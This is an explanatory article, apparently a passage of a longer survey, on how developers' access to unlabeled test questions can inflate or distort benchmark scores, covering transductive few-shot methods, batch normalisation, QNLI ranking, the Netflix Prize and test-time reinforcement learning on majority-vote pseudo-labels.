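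On ARC, a set of science exam questions, most models scored higher on the question-only matches than on unmatched questions, which Li and colleagues treat as a sign of unfair advantage. But they found only 53 such matches, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. Agreement between models adds little evidence, because they all answered largely the same questions.

MMLU, with 678 question-only matches, shows the opposite pattern. Twelve of 15 models scored lower on all matched questions together than on either the unmatched questions or the questions matched with their answers. Those 12 must therefore have scored lower on the question-only matches than on the unmatched questions. Seeing a question in advance is unlikely to make it harder for a model, so the groups probably already differed in difficulty.

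The search method makes such differences likely. A page counted as a match if it contained roughly three quarters of the combined wording of the question and answer. A page without the answer can meet that threshold only if the question is much longer than the answer, so the question-only group tends to contain long questions with short answers. Questions that circulate online may also deal with better-known facts, which models can learn from other pages. In a controlled experiment, the researcher decides which questions the model sees, so exposure is not linked to difficulty in this way.

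Li and colleagues note that more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension tests matched the training data of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Each input in such tests includes a passage, often from a public website. When OpenAI's researchers inspected some of the matches by hand, they found the passages in the training data but not the questions and answers. GPT-3 had therefore been trained on a large part of many test inputs. Researchers can't tell whether this helped by comparing scores on matched and unmatched items, because the few unmatched items use less widely copied passages, which may be easier or harder for other reasons.

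### When unlabeled test inputs do bias a score

Statisticians face a similar question when they rescale measurements, discard some of them or merge rare categories before fitting a model. If they base these steps on all the data, including the items held back for testing, the test inputs influence the model even though their labels do not. The practice is common. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) reviewed 20 articles in *Science* that tested predictive models on held-out data and found the practice in seven.

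*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a leading textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), allows analysts to use unlabeled test data when selecting features. In its example, an analyst keeps the 1,000 measurements that vary most across all samples before setting any samples aside. The book says this step "does not give the predictors an unfair advantage" because it ignores the labels. Moscovich and Rosset show that this is not true in general, and that the resulting bias can make a model look better or worse than it is.

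In one of their examples, items fall into 20 equally common categories, each with its own fixed value, and the analyst has 20 labeled training items and one test item. The analyst counts how often each category occurs among all 21 items and treats those that occur fewer than twice as rare. The model predicts zero for rare categories and otherwise predicts the value it saw in training. The values are scaled so that predicting zero gives an average squared error of 1.

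The test item already supplies one occurrence of its own category, so a single training item from that category is enough to keep it from being rare. The chance that the training set contains none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A new item gets no such help: the chance that its category occurs at most once among the 21 items is about 72%. The expected error is therefore 0.36 on the test item and 0.72 on new items. The test makes the model's error look half as large as it really is, although the analyst never used the test label. With C categories and n training items, the error on the test item is too low by

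(n/C)(1 − 1/C)ⁿ

which shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

In Moscovich and Rosset's simulations, selecting the measurements that vary most, much as the textbook suggests, had the opposite effect, making the model do worse on the test items than on new ones. The selection favours measurements on which the test items happen to have extreme values. With few training items, the model's estimate of how much each measurement matters is imprecise, and extreme values magnify the resulting errors. In one simulation with 20 to 25 training items, the effect was large enough to lead to the wrong choice of model, because the fitted model appeared worse than always predicting zero but was better on new data.

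Real data can also show bias. Moscovich and Rosset report that Hornung and colleagues (2015) found it in measurements of gene activity. Compressing the measurements of all samples into a few summary variables before testing made the results too optimistic, while normalising the measurements with a standard method had no substantial effect.

The bias has no general limit. Moscovich and Rosset prove this with a deliberately artificial preprocessing step that leaves every input in the original data unchanged and replaces any other input with one fixed value. A model that relies on this step can be perfect on the test and useless on new inputs, however much data the analyst has.

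With the more ordinary procedures they studied, the bias disappears as the data grows and everything else stays the same, because a few test inputs then hardly affect the preparation. This may be why training on question text has so little test-specific effect on language models. A model already trained on billions of words changes only slightly when trained on a few hundred more questions, and other questions of the same kind would change it in much the same way. Dubey tested whether the bias shrinks as the number of unlabeled texts rises from 50 to 500 and found no trend, but the test-specific gain was already close to zero with 50 texts.

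## Using regularities of the test set as a whole

A developer who has all the test questions can use the others to help answer each one. The test may contain equal numbers of each answer. Its inputs may all differ from the training data in the same way, such as photographs that are all blurred. Two questions may be linked so that only one of them can have the answer "yes". Some of the largest gains from seeing the questions without the answers come from patterns that the organisers built into the test, often unintentionally.

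### Known class proportions

Suppose a model gives each item a score and labels it positive if the score is above a cutoff. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is +1 for positive items and −1 for negative items. If the cutoff is wrongly set at −1, the model gets 97.7% of the positives right but only 50% of the negatives, so its accuracy is 73.9% on a test with equal numbers of both.

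A developer who knows that exactly half the items are positive can sort them by score and label the top half positive. This moves the cutoff to the median, close to 0, and raises accuracy to 84.1% without using any true labels.

The trick only corrects a bias in the cutoff, so the model gets no better at telling positives from negatives. A model with its cutoff at −0.2 would already score 83.7% and would gain less than half a point from the trick. Most of the gain also doesn't depend on seeing the test items themselves, because the median of other unlabeled items from the same balanced source would give nearly the same cutoff.

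Knowing the proportions helps the developer more when the groups are small. If the items come in pairs with one positive each, the developer can label the higher-scoring item of each pair positive. The positive item's score minus the negative item's has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so this labeling is correct 92.1% of the time. That is 8 points better than the best single cutoff on the same scores. The developer couldn't get this gain from other unlabeled items, because it depends on which items are paired in this test.

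A wrong belief about the proportions lowers accuracy. If 80% of the items are positive and the developer still cuts at the median, accuracy is 68.3%, compared with 88.2% at the supposedly bad cutoff of −1.

### Few-shot image classification

This problem arose on a large scale in few-shot image classification, where a model sorts images into classes for which it has only a few labeled examples. A typical task has five new classes, one to 20 labeled images of each, and 75 unlabeled test images. Inductive methods classify the test images one at a time, while transductive methods classify all 75 together. The best transductive methods scored up to 10% higher than inductive methods.

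The standard tasks, however, contained exactly 15 test images of each class. *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2022) instead drew the class proportions at random. A class still had 15 images on average, but with a standard deviation of about nine. The paper compared the methods over 10,000 tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent on miniImageNet, a standard collection of small photographs, with the same type of network throughout.

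| Method | 1 label per class, equal classes | 1 label, varying classes | 5 labels per class, equal classes | 5 labels, varying classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot (inductive) | about 63.0 | 63.0 | about 80.1 | 80.1 |
| PT-MAP | 76.9 | 60.1 | 85.3 | 67.1 |
| TIM | 71.8 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 79.8 |
| LaplacianShot | 70.1 | 65.4 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| BD-CSPN | 69.4 | 67.0 | 82.0 | 80.2 |

With one label per class, PT-MAP went from 14 points ahead of SimpleShot, the inductive method, to 3 points behind it. LaplacianShot kept about a third of its lead, TIM kept half, and BD-CSPN kept somewhat more than half. With five labels per class, TIM fell slightly below SimpleShot and BD-CSPN matched it.

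PT-MAP lost the most because it always assumes that classes are equal in size. It assigns exactly a fifth of the test images to each class, much as cutting at the median puts half the items on each side.

TIM has a softer preference for equal classes, which comes from its use of entropy. The entropy of a prediction is

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. It is zero when the model is certain and highest when all K classes are equally likely. TIM adjusts its classifier to make the entropy of each single prediction low and the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, p̂, high. Veilleux and colleagues point out that the second quantity equals

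H(p̂) = log K − KL(p̂ ‖ uniform)

where KL measures how far p̂ is from equal shares. Raising it therefore pushes the predicted classes towards equal size. Dropping this term makes the results even worse, because the classifier can then become confident by putting every image in one class. (Joachims' transductive support vector machine needed a fixed share of positives for the same reason.) Giving the term less weight helps a good deal, and the TIM figures in the table already include that adjustment.

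Some of the transductive gain remained when classes were unequal in size. α-TIM, a version of TIM that Veilleux and colleagues designed to tolerate unequal classes, scored 67.4% with one label per class and 82.5% with five when the proportions varied, which was 4.4 and 2.4 points above SimpleShot. These gains don't separate the effect of seeing the test images from the effect of having any unlabeled images of the same five classes, because nobody tested the method with other such images.

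Later researchers took up the criticism, but their tests can still have regularities. *Transductive Zero-Shot and Few-Shot CLIP* (2024) used what it calls a realistic protocol, in which class sizes vary but each batch contains images from exactly five classes. On Food101, for example, which has 101 classes, a method that sees the whole batch can infer that most classes are absent, while one that sees a single image at a time has to consider them all.

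### Statistics of a test batch

A method can also depend on the other test inputs without anyone having intended it. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network at each layer. A value a becomes

a′ = γ(a − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation, and γ and β are learned parameters. During training, the network computes μ and σ over the current batch of images. In testing, it normally uses averages stored during training, so that each image gets the same prediction whatever else is in the batch.

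MAML, an influential few-shot method, computed μ and σ from the test batch instead, and many later methods copied it. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) drew attention to this practice. Nichol and colleagues found that sharing information between test images in this way improved results in every case they tried. It also made methods harder to compare. On miniImageNet, a simplified MAML scored 48.1% with shared statistics, while Nichol and colleagues' own method, Reptile, scored 47.1% without them. A reader who didn't know about the shared statistics would have taken MAML for the better method.

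*TaskNorm* (Bronskill, Gordon et al., 2020) showed how much a trained MAML model depends on the batch of test images it receives. On miniImageNet, with five classes and five labeled images of each, the model scored 59.7% when it received all the test images at once, 30.3% when it received one image at a time, and 27.2% when it received one class at a time. Guessing would score 20%. If a batch contains only cats, subtracting the batch average probably removes much of what distinguishes them from other classes.

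The drop of 30 points overstates what the test images contributed, because the model had trained with batch statistics and was then tested without them. A fairer comparison is with a model trained to take μ and σ from the labeled examples alone, which scored 58.6%. Compared with that model, using the test batch added about one point, which is within the margin of error. With only one labeled image per class, the difference was about four points (45.5% against 41.6%), and the 95% intervals did not overlap.

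On Meta-Dataset, a larger and more varied collection of tasks, test-batch statistics lost their advantage. Bronskill and colleagues' own normalisation method, which uses only the labeled examples and the image being classified, had a better average rank. They suspect this is because the tasks have more labeled examples and classes of unequal size. They also ask researchers to say when a method is transductive, which few had done for batch normalisation.

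Batch statistics help much more when the test images differ from the training images. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) used standard image tests to which other researchers had added 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. On the most severely corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a ten-class test, a network using its stored averages got 40.8% of the images wrong. Recomputing μ and σ on the test images cut the error to 17.3%.

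Tent also adjusts γ and β, less than 1% of the network's parameters, to lower the average entropy of the predictions. This reduced the error to 14.3%. On CIFAR-100, the three error rates were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. Confident predictions are more often right, so a change that makes the network more confident across a whole batch tends to make it more accurate. The method would be pointless on a single image, because the network could lower the entropy just by becoming more confident in its first guess.

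On ImageNet-C, a test of corrupted images in 1,000 classes, Tent reduced the error from 49.9% with batch statistics alone to 44.0%. The network classified each batch before adjusting γ and β on it, so each adjustment could help only with later batches. The 5.9-point improvement therefore came from other images with the same corruption, which makes it a general gain. When the network adjusted to all the test images first and then classified them, the error was 42.3%. Some of the further 1.7-point improvement may be test-specific, but the network had also adjusted to far more images by the time it classified the first ones.

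Such gains inflate a score only if the system can't adapt in the same way in use. A camera that films in fog all day can adapt this way, but a service that receives unrelated images from many users can't.

Adapting to the test inputs can also lower accuracy. When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers, it got 71.3% wrong without adaptation and 79.8% wrong with Tent. Making the network more confident doesn't help if most of its initial predictions are wrong. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes similar problems in later work, where adapting on inputs the model is very unsure about can lower accuracy and errors can build up as adaptation continues.

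### Ranking answers in QNLI

The clearest case in language testing is QNLI, one of the nine tasks in GLUE, a benchmark whose test answers are withheld. Each item pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia, and the model must decide whether the sentence contains the answer. The organisers made these pairs from an older reading test in which each question came with a whole paragraph. According to *BERT* (2018), which introduced the model of that name, the wrong sentences come from the same paragraph as the right one. *GLUE* (2018) adds that the organisers selected pairs to balance the dataset and favoured questions with a tempting wrong sentence.

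The task was meant to be a series of separate yes-or-no decisions. But a developer who groups the items by question knows that one sentence in each group should be right, and can pick the best one instead of judging whether each is good enough.

*Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019) measured the difference on QNLI's development set, a practice set with public labels. BERT scored 90.5% when it classified each question-sentence pair separately. The same pretrained model scored 96.1%, with fewer than half as many errors, when it was fine-tuned to rank the candidate sentences for each question.

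Comparing paired items should produce a gain of about this size. In the two-distribution example, a model that scores 90.5% with the best single cutoff would score 96.8% if it compared one right and one wrong sentence for each question. Comparison at test time could therefore account for the whole 5.6-point gain, but it was not the only difference, because the ranking model was also trained differently.

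GLUE's organisers replaced this version of QNLI on January 30, 2019. Liu and colleagues' full system, which had also trained on GLUE's other tasks, led BERT by 6.9 points on the old development set but by only 0.5 on the new one. *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) notes that BERT's larger version gained 1.6 points on the revised test set, so the new test was not harder in itself. Most of the earlier lead therefore probably came from the ranking.

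By July 2019, leading entries were using ranking again, in another form. They collected candidate answers from the training set, compared them with one another and marked only one as correct for each question. *RoBERTa* (2019), which introduced an improved version of BERT, says that this "significantly simplifies the task" and means the results can't be compared directly with BERT's. *RoBERTa* nevertheless used ranking for its leaderboard entry, which scored 98.9%. As a plain classifier, the model scored 94.7% on the development set.

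The leaderboard score also came from several models combined rather than one, and from the test set rather than the development set. On GLUE's other tasks, these two changes moved RoBERTa's scores by between −2.3 and +1.6 points. The QNLI score rose by 4.2 points, more than on any other task, and ranking is the most likely reason for most of that rise.

Links between items can also lower a model's score. In WNLI, another GLUE task, sentences from the training set often reappeared in the development set with a different second sentence and the opposite label. A model that memorised the training set could therefore score far below chance. A developer who noticed the pattern could have reversed the memorised labels and scored very well, even if the model didn't understand the sentences.

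### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 the film rental company Netflix offered a prize to the first team that could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released over 100 million ratings, on a scale of one to five stars, from about 480,000 customers. The test inputs were a "qualifying" set of 2,817,131 further customer-film pairs with the ratings withheld (*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, 2012).

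The list of pairs was informative even without the ratings, because people choose what to watch. A customer who rated six horror films probably likes horror, whatever the ratings were. According to *Feature-Weighted Linear Stacking* (2009), Netflix built the list from each customer's nine most recent ratings and withheld about two thirds of them, so contestants learned of roughly six more films that each customer had rated. This added a good deal to what they knew about a customer with only ten ratings, but little for someone with hundreds.

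Contestants blended many models and many kinds of information, so the winning score doesn't show how much the list contributed, but even a small contribution would have mattered. The contest measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true ratings. Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9514, and the 2009 winner had an error of 0.8554. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) calls a difference of 0.01 large in this contest, since the leading teams took a year to reduce the error from 0.8712 to 0.8616.

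Unlike a better cutoff, this information is specific to the test. A list of films rated by other customers would be of little help in predicting the ratings of the customers in the test. Netflix would also lack this information in practice, because when it decides whether to recommend a film, it doesn't yet know whether the customer will watch and rate it, or which other films they will choose that month.

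### Regularities in language-model benchmarks

Fixed proportions of answers are still common in tests with yes-or-no questions. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a harder successor to GLUE, reports the score a system would get on each test set by always giving the most frequent answer, which is also that answer's share of the test set.

| SuperGLUE task | What the model decides | Share of the most frequent answer |
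|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | yes or no, from a passage | 62.3% |
| RTE | whether one text implies another | 50.3% |
| WiC | whether a word has the same meaning twice | 50.0% |
| WSC | whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 65.1% |

A developer could use these shares to set a cutoff, as in the median example. The gain would be small for a model that already gives each answer about as often as that answer is correct.

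Groups of related questions give a system more information. SuperGLUE's MultiRC task has 1,800 candidate answers to 166 test questions, and several answers to one question may be right. One item asks whether a girl's sick friend recovered. Its candidates include "Yes", "No", "Yes, she recovered" and "No, she didn't recover". A system that judges these four together can avoid contradicting itself, and if it is confident about one, it can infer the other three.

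The QNLI format is also still in use. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) presents a Turkish counterpart to GLUE, for which a language model wrote ten questions about each Wikipedia paragraph. The benchmark's developers then paired the questions with sentences and labeled each pair by whether the sentence contains the answer. Unless the release separates the pairs that share a question, a model developer can rank each question's sentences as entrants did in 2019.

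SuperGLUE's rules forbid using regularities of the test set as a whole. Entrants may not use the unlabeled test data in developing their systems, and a system's answer to one test item may not depend on any of the others. The second rule prohibits cutting at the median, using batch statistics, and ranking.

Tests with free-form answers to unrelated problems have few regularities to exploit. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, each answer is a number, and no number is common enough that knowing its frequency would help. The answer to one problem also doesn't help to solve another. GSM-Symbolic, however, contains many variants of each problem, so a developer could check whether a model solves them all by the same method.

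Most language models normally use layer normalisation or a close relative of it, which computes the mean and spread separately for each input, so batch statistics are not a concern for them. Evaluators also usually give the model each question separately. Under these conditions, the model can't compare test questions while it answers them, so a developer who wants to exploit a regularity has to do so in training or by adjusting the answers before they are scored.

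## Training on the model's own answers to the test questions

A developer who has the questions can also have the model answer them and then train it on those answers, which are called pseudo-labels. Unlike training on the question text, this self-training directly changes the probability the model assigns to each answer. It has produced some of the largest gains measured from question-only exposure, including more than 20 points on several mathematics tests.

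### From pseudo-labels to language models

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) describes a simple version for image classifiers. At every training step, the network gives each unlabeled image the class it currently considers most probable, and trains on these pseudo-labels alongside the true labels. The pseudo-labels start with zero weight and gain weight as training goes on, because the early guesses are poor. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained on 600 labeled images got 8.57% of the test images wrong. Adding pseudo-labels for the rest of the training images cut this to 5.03%. The unlabeled images did not include the test images, so none of the gain came from access to the test set.

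A developer can use this method on the test items. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, often gives entrants a file of the test inputs, which they can label with their own model and add to the training data. The main danger is that the model learns to repeat its own mistakes. *Semi-Supervised Segmentation of Salt Bodies in Seismic Images* (2019) describes a common precaution, which is to work in rounds, drop low-confidence pseudo-labels, and reset the model's parameters before each round so that errors don't build up.

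Entrants in translation contests have the same opportunity, since they receive the sentences to translate. *The USYD-JD Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2021* (2021) describes an entry whose developers translated the official validation and test sentences with their best model and then fine-tuned on the results. As the models adapted to that kind of text, their scores rose on the official validation set but fell on sentences held out from the ordinary training data.

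In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) applied self-training to a language model with 540 billion parameters. They had it write several worked solutions to each unlabeled question, then fine-tuned it on the solutions whose final answer it reached consistently. Its score rose from 74.4% to 82.1% on the GSM8K mathematics problems and from 78.2% to 83.0% on DROP, a reading test.

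### How test-time reinforcement learning works

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied self-training to the test questions themselves, using reinforcement learning. In this form of training, the model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those with high rewards. The name TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. It is a kind of test-time training, which means updating a model's parameters on the test inputs before it answers them. For each benchmark, the procedure is as follows:

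1. Sample 64 responses to a question and extract the final answer from each.
2. Take the most frequent answer as the label. This is a majority vote, although the winner may have far less than half the votes.
3. Keep 32 of the 64 responses and give each a reward according to whether its answer matches the label.
4. Update the model's parameters to favour the rewarded responses.
5. Repeat with the updated model, which produces new responses and therefore new labels.

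Zuo and colleagues went through the 500 problems of one test 10 times and the 30 problems of another 80 times. If ŷᵢ is the answer in response i and y is the majority answer, the reward is

R(ŷᵢ, y) = 1 if ŷᵢ = y, and 0 otherwise

No true answer enters this formula. The update then compares responses to the same question. It subtracts the average reward μ for that question and divides by the standard deviation σ:

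Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ

Training makes a response more probable if its A is positive and less probable if it is negative. If half the responses match the label, A is +1 for the matching responses and −1 for the others. If only a fifth match, A is +2 and −0.5, so each matching response is reinforced more strongly when fewer responses match. If all the responses agree, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing more from that question.

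He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this repetition leads. They assume that training maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current model. If the majority answer has probability p, and a round of training ran all the way to its optimum, the new probability would be

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at a probability of 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates move the probability only part of the way each time. But according to He and colleagues, the model ends up giving only that answer as long as it keeps its lead and every update raises its probability. This happens whether the answer is right or wrong.

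### An example with 30 questions

Take a test of 30 questions and a model that answers each of them many times. On 12 questions, the right answer leads with a 50% share of the responses. On the other 18, it has a share of only 5%, and a wrong answer leads. Pass@1 is

(12 × 0.50 + 18 × 0.05)/30 = 0.23

or 23%. Now suppose that self-training makes the model give its leading answer every time. It is then always right on the 12 questions and always wrong on the 18, so it scores 12/30, or 40%. The score has risen by 17 points, although the model has learned to solve nothing new. Being consistent on the 12 questions added 20 points, and losing the occasional right answers on the 18 cost 3.

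The developer could have reached the same 40% without any training, by sampling the original model 64 times per question and submitting the majority answers. Researchers usually report such a score separately from pass@1, because it takes many attempts per question. Self-training teaches the model to give those majority answers in a single attempt. This helps anyone who asks the model these questions, but a reader who sees pass@1 rise from 23% to 40% could easily mistake the rise for new mathematical ability.

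The same process can also lower a score. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time on every question and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, pass@1 falls from 30% to zero. The outcome depends on how many questions have the right answer as the model's most common answer, which is hard to infer from the initial pass@1.

### Measured gains

Zuo and colleagues tested TTRL on three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a difficult contest for American high-school students, AMC has problems from easier contests, and MATH-500 has 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table gives pass@1 in percent before and after training on each test's questions.

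| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
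| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0.0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | not tested |

Alibaba's Qwen models gained the most, especially the two that specialise in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 27 points on AIME 2024, equivalent to solving eight more problems, and 37 points on MATH-500. Llama and Mistral models gained less. Changes on the science questions were small for all the models, and the 1.4-point drop for Qwen2.5-Math-7B amounts to about three questions, well within chance error.

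Other researchers have obtained similar figures. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reran TTRL on Qwen3-8B, and the model's score rose from 26.5% to 47.1% on AIME 2024 but only from 20.7% to 27.4% on AIME 2025. Scores can also rise without changing the model's parameters. *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) put similar test questions into the prompt along with feedback based on majority votes, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 7.9% to 18.8%, though the method's final answers were themselves majority votes.

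How much a model gains depends heavily on its starting state. Most of the Qwen2.5 models in the table had been pretrained but had not received the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and present its answers properly. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied TTRL to "Instruct" versions, which had received that training. The two studies compare as follows on MATH-500.

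| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7 | 73.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.2 | 77.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 80.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.0 | 79.5 | 5.5 |

The smaller mathematics model needed TTRL to reach the score its Instruct version started with. The studies used somewhat different settings, but that is unlikely to explain differences of 15 to 35 points in the gain. Much of the pretrained models' gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected way, which a finished product can already do. The Instruct versions gained more on harder tests, with 8 points each on AIME 2024 and 7 to 10 points on AMC.

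In a larger set of experiments, *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) applied TTRL to seven models on six test sets, with three runs for each of the 42 combinations, and also found gains, averaging 20.4 points. Two of the six sets are subsets of MATH-500, so the 42 results are not independent. Some of the starting scores are also implausibly low. On GPQA-Diamond, where guessing would score 25%, Mistral-Nemo began at 3.3% and finished at 24.6%. Qwen3-8B began at 10.9% and finished at 42.0%, below the 48.1% that Zuo and colleagues measured before training.

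Llama-3.1-8B finished with almost the same AMC score in two studies, 31.3% and 32.3%, but it started at 4.5% in Mehrish and Vascon's study and 23.3% in Zuo and colleagues'. The reported gains were therefore 27 and 9 points. A model scores far below chance on multiple-choice questions when the scoring program can't find an answer in its responses, for example because the response runs out of space or puts the answer in the wrong format. Majority voting can correct this without any knowledge of the subject, because only responses with a readable answer can agree on one. A 20-point gain from such a low starting score therefore partly reflects answers that the program couldn't read in the first test.

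### Going beyond the first majority vote

In the 30-question example, the trained model can't score more than 40%, the share of questions on which the right answer led at the start. Zuo and colleagues treat the initial majority-vote score as the natural ceiling for older self-training methods, such as that of Huang and colleagues, which fine-tune the model on the responses that win its vote. TTRL exceeded that score on AMC, where the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged over 20 points more on a single attempt than the initial model scored by majority vote over 16 attempts. The trained model's own majority-vote score also improved, which wouldn't happen if training only made it repeat the answers that led the initial vote.

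This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every question. An update that favours a well-organised solution to one problem also changes how the model approaches the others, and a right answer that was second most likely may become the most likely. The next round then uses a better label. The calculation by He and colleagues omits this effect because it assumes that each question's most likely answer never changes.

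Their experiments separate the two effects. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, rewarding it for confidence instead of agreement. This rarely corrected the model's answer to the problem it was trained on. Its preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one, and training didn't change whether it was right on the other 22. But when they trained the model on each of six problems for which the most rewarded response was usually wrong, it learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

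He and colleagues also picked 32 problems for which nearly all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong, and trained the model on its majority answers. After 100 steps, every label was wrong. Scores on AIME 2024 and AMC, which were not part of the training, still rose. The model can't have learned correct answers from these labels, so it must have learned something else, such as a more settled way of working through a problem. It could get that kind of benefit without training on the test questions.

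Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found both gains and losses. On MATH-500, after training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of the problems that its initial majority vote had answered correctly, but not the other 10%. It also solved some problems that the vote had answered incorrectly.

On AIME 2024, most of the gain may come from majority voting alone. The first round of majority labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 37% correct, and the trained model scored 40.2%, a difference of about one problem. The comparison is rough because the answers used for the labels were sampled more randomly than those in the final test. Zuo and colleagues report, however, that the trained model beat the initial vote by a considerable margin on every benchmark when they sampled 64 responses per question.

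They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers as labels, which is cheating and should give the highest score that this kind of training can reach. The accuracy curve for TTRL stayed close to the curve for this run. So when a model's majority vote is mostly right, a developer can gain almost as much from training on the test questions without the answers as with them. MATH-500 is an easy case because models of this type can already produce the right answer to most of its problems.

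### Why wrong labels still gave mostly right rewards

TTRL's success on AIME 2024 is harder to explain, because almost two thirds of the labels were wrong at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong label can still produce the right reward, which they call a "lucky hit". If the true answer is 70 and the label is 12, a response of 35 gets a reward of 0, just as it would if the label were correct.

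In the 30-question example, suppose that the leading wrong answers have a share of 15% each. Only 12 of the 30 labels are right, or 40%. On the other 18 questions, the reward is wrong for the 15% of responses that match the label and for the 5% that are actually right. For the remaining 80%, the reward of 0 is correct. Counting all 30 questions,

(12 × 1 + 18 × 0.80)/30 = 0.88

so 88% of the rewards are right. Zuo and colleagues measured something very similar for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, where 37% of the initial labels and 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, and the most frequent answer accounted for only 16.6% of responses on average.

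The figure of 92% makes the rewards look more informative than they are. For a model with a pass@1 of 12.9%, a rule that gave every response a reward of 0 would be right about 87% of the time, because that is how often the responses are wrong, but the model would learn nothing from it. The share of positive rewards that goes to right answers matters more. In the example, right answers receive 12 × 0.50 = 6 units of reward and wrong answers receive 18 × 0.15 = 2.7 units, so 31% of the positive rewards reinforce a mistake.

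Lucky hits also become rarer as training goes on. If a wrong answer grows from 15% to 60% of the responses to a question, at least 60% of the rewards for that question are then wrong. On AIME 2024, however, reward accuracy stayed above 75% throughout training, even though label accuracy rarely passed 50%.

On multiple-choice questions, wrong answers are spread over only a few options. If a model picks the right option out of four 30% of the time and its most common answer is a wrong option it picks 40% of the time, 70% of the rewards are wrong from the start. This may be one reason TTRL improved most models so little on GPQA-Diamond. The method is much better suited to contest problems whose answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

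### When the majority is wrong

Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes of a wrong majority label. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or it may be right but lose the vote by chance because the sample is small. Take a question with two possible answers, and let ρ be the probability that the model gives the right one. The chance that a vote among m responses picks the less probable answer is at most

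exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

which shrinks quickly as m grows. More samples therefore protect a right answer that is in the lead. They do the opposite for one that is behind. If ρ is 40%, the right answer wins 21% of votes among 15 responses but only about 5% of votes among 63.

Training then reinforces the mistake. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, its responses to each problem came to agree almost completely, while label accuracy stayed close to zero. Its score fell from 0.8% to zero. The next table gives their TTRL results on that test and on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question.

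| Model | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8 → collapse | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4 → 3.3 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1 → 17.4 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0 → 15.2 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3 → collapse | 43.5 → collapse |

The smallest general model fell almost 29 points on MMLU-Pro, to about the level of guessing. Models that started higher mostly gained, but the starting score doesn't reliably predict the change. Of two models that started at around 54% on MMLU-Pro, one lost 8 points and the other gained 11.

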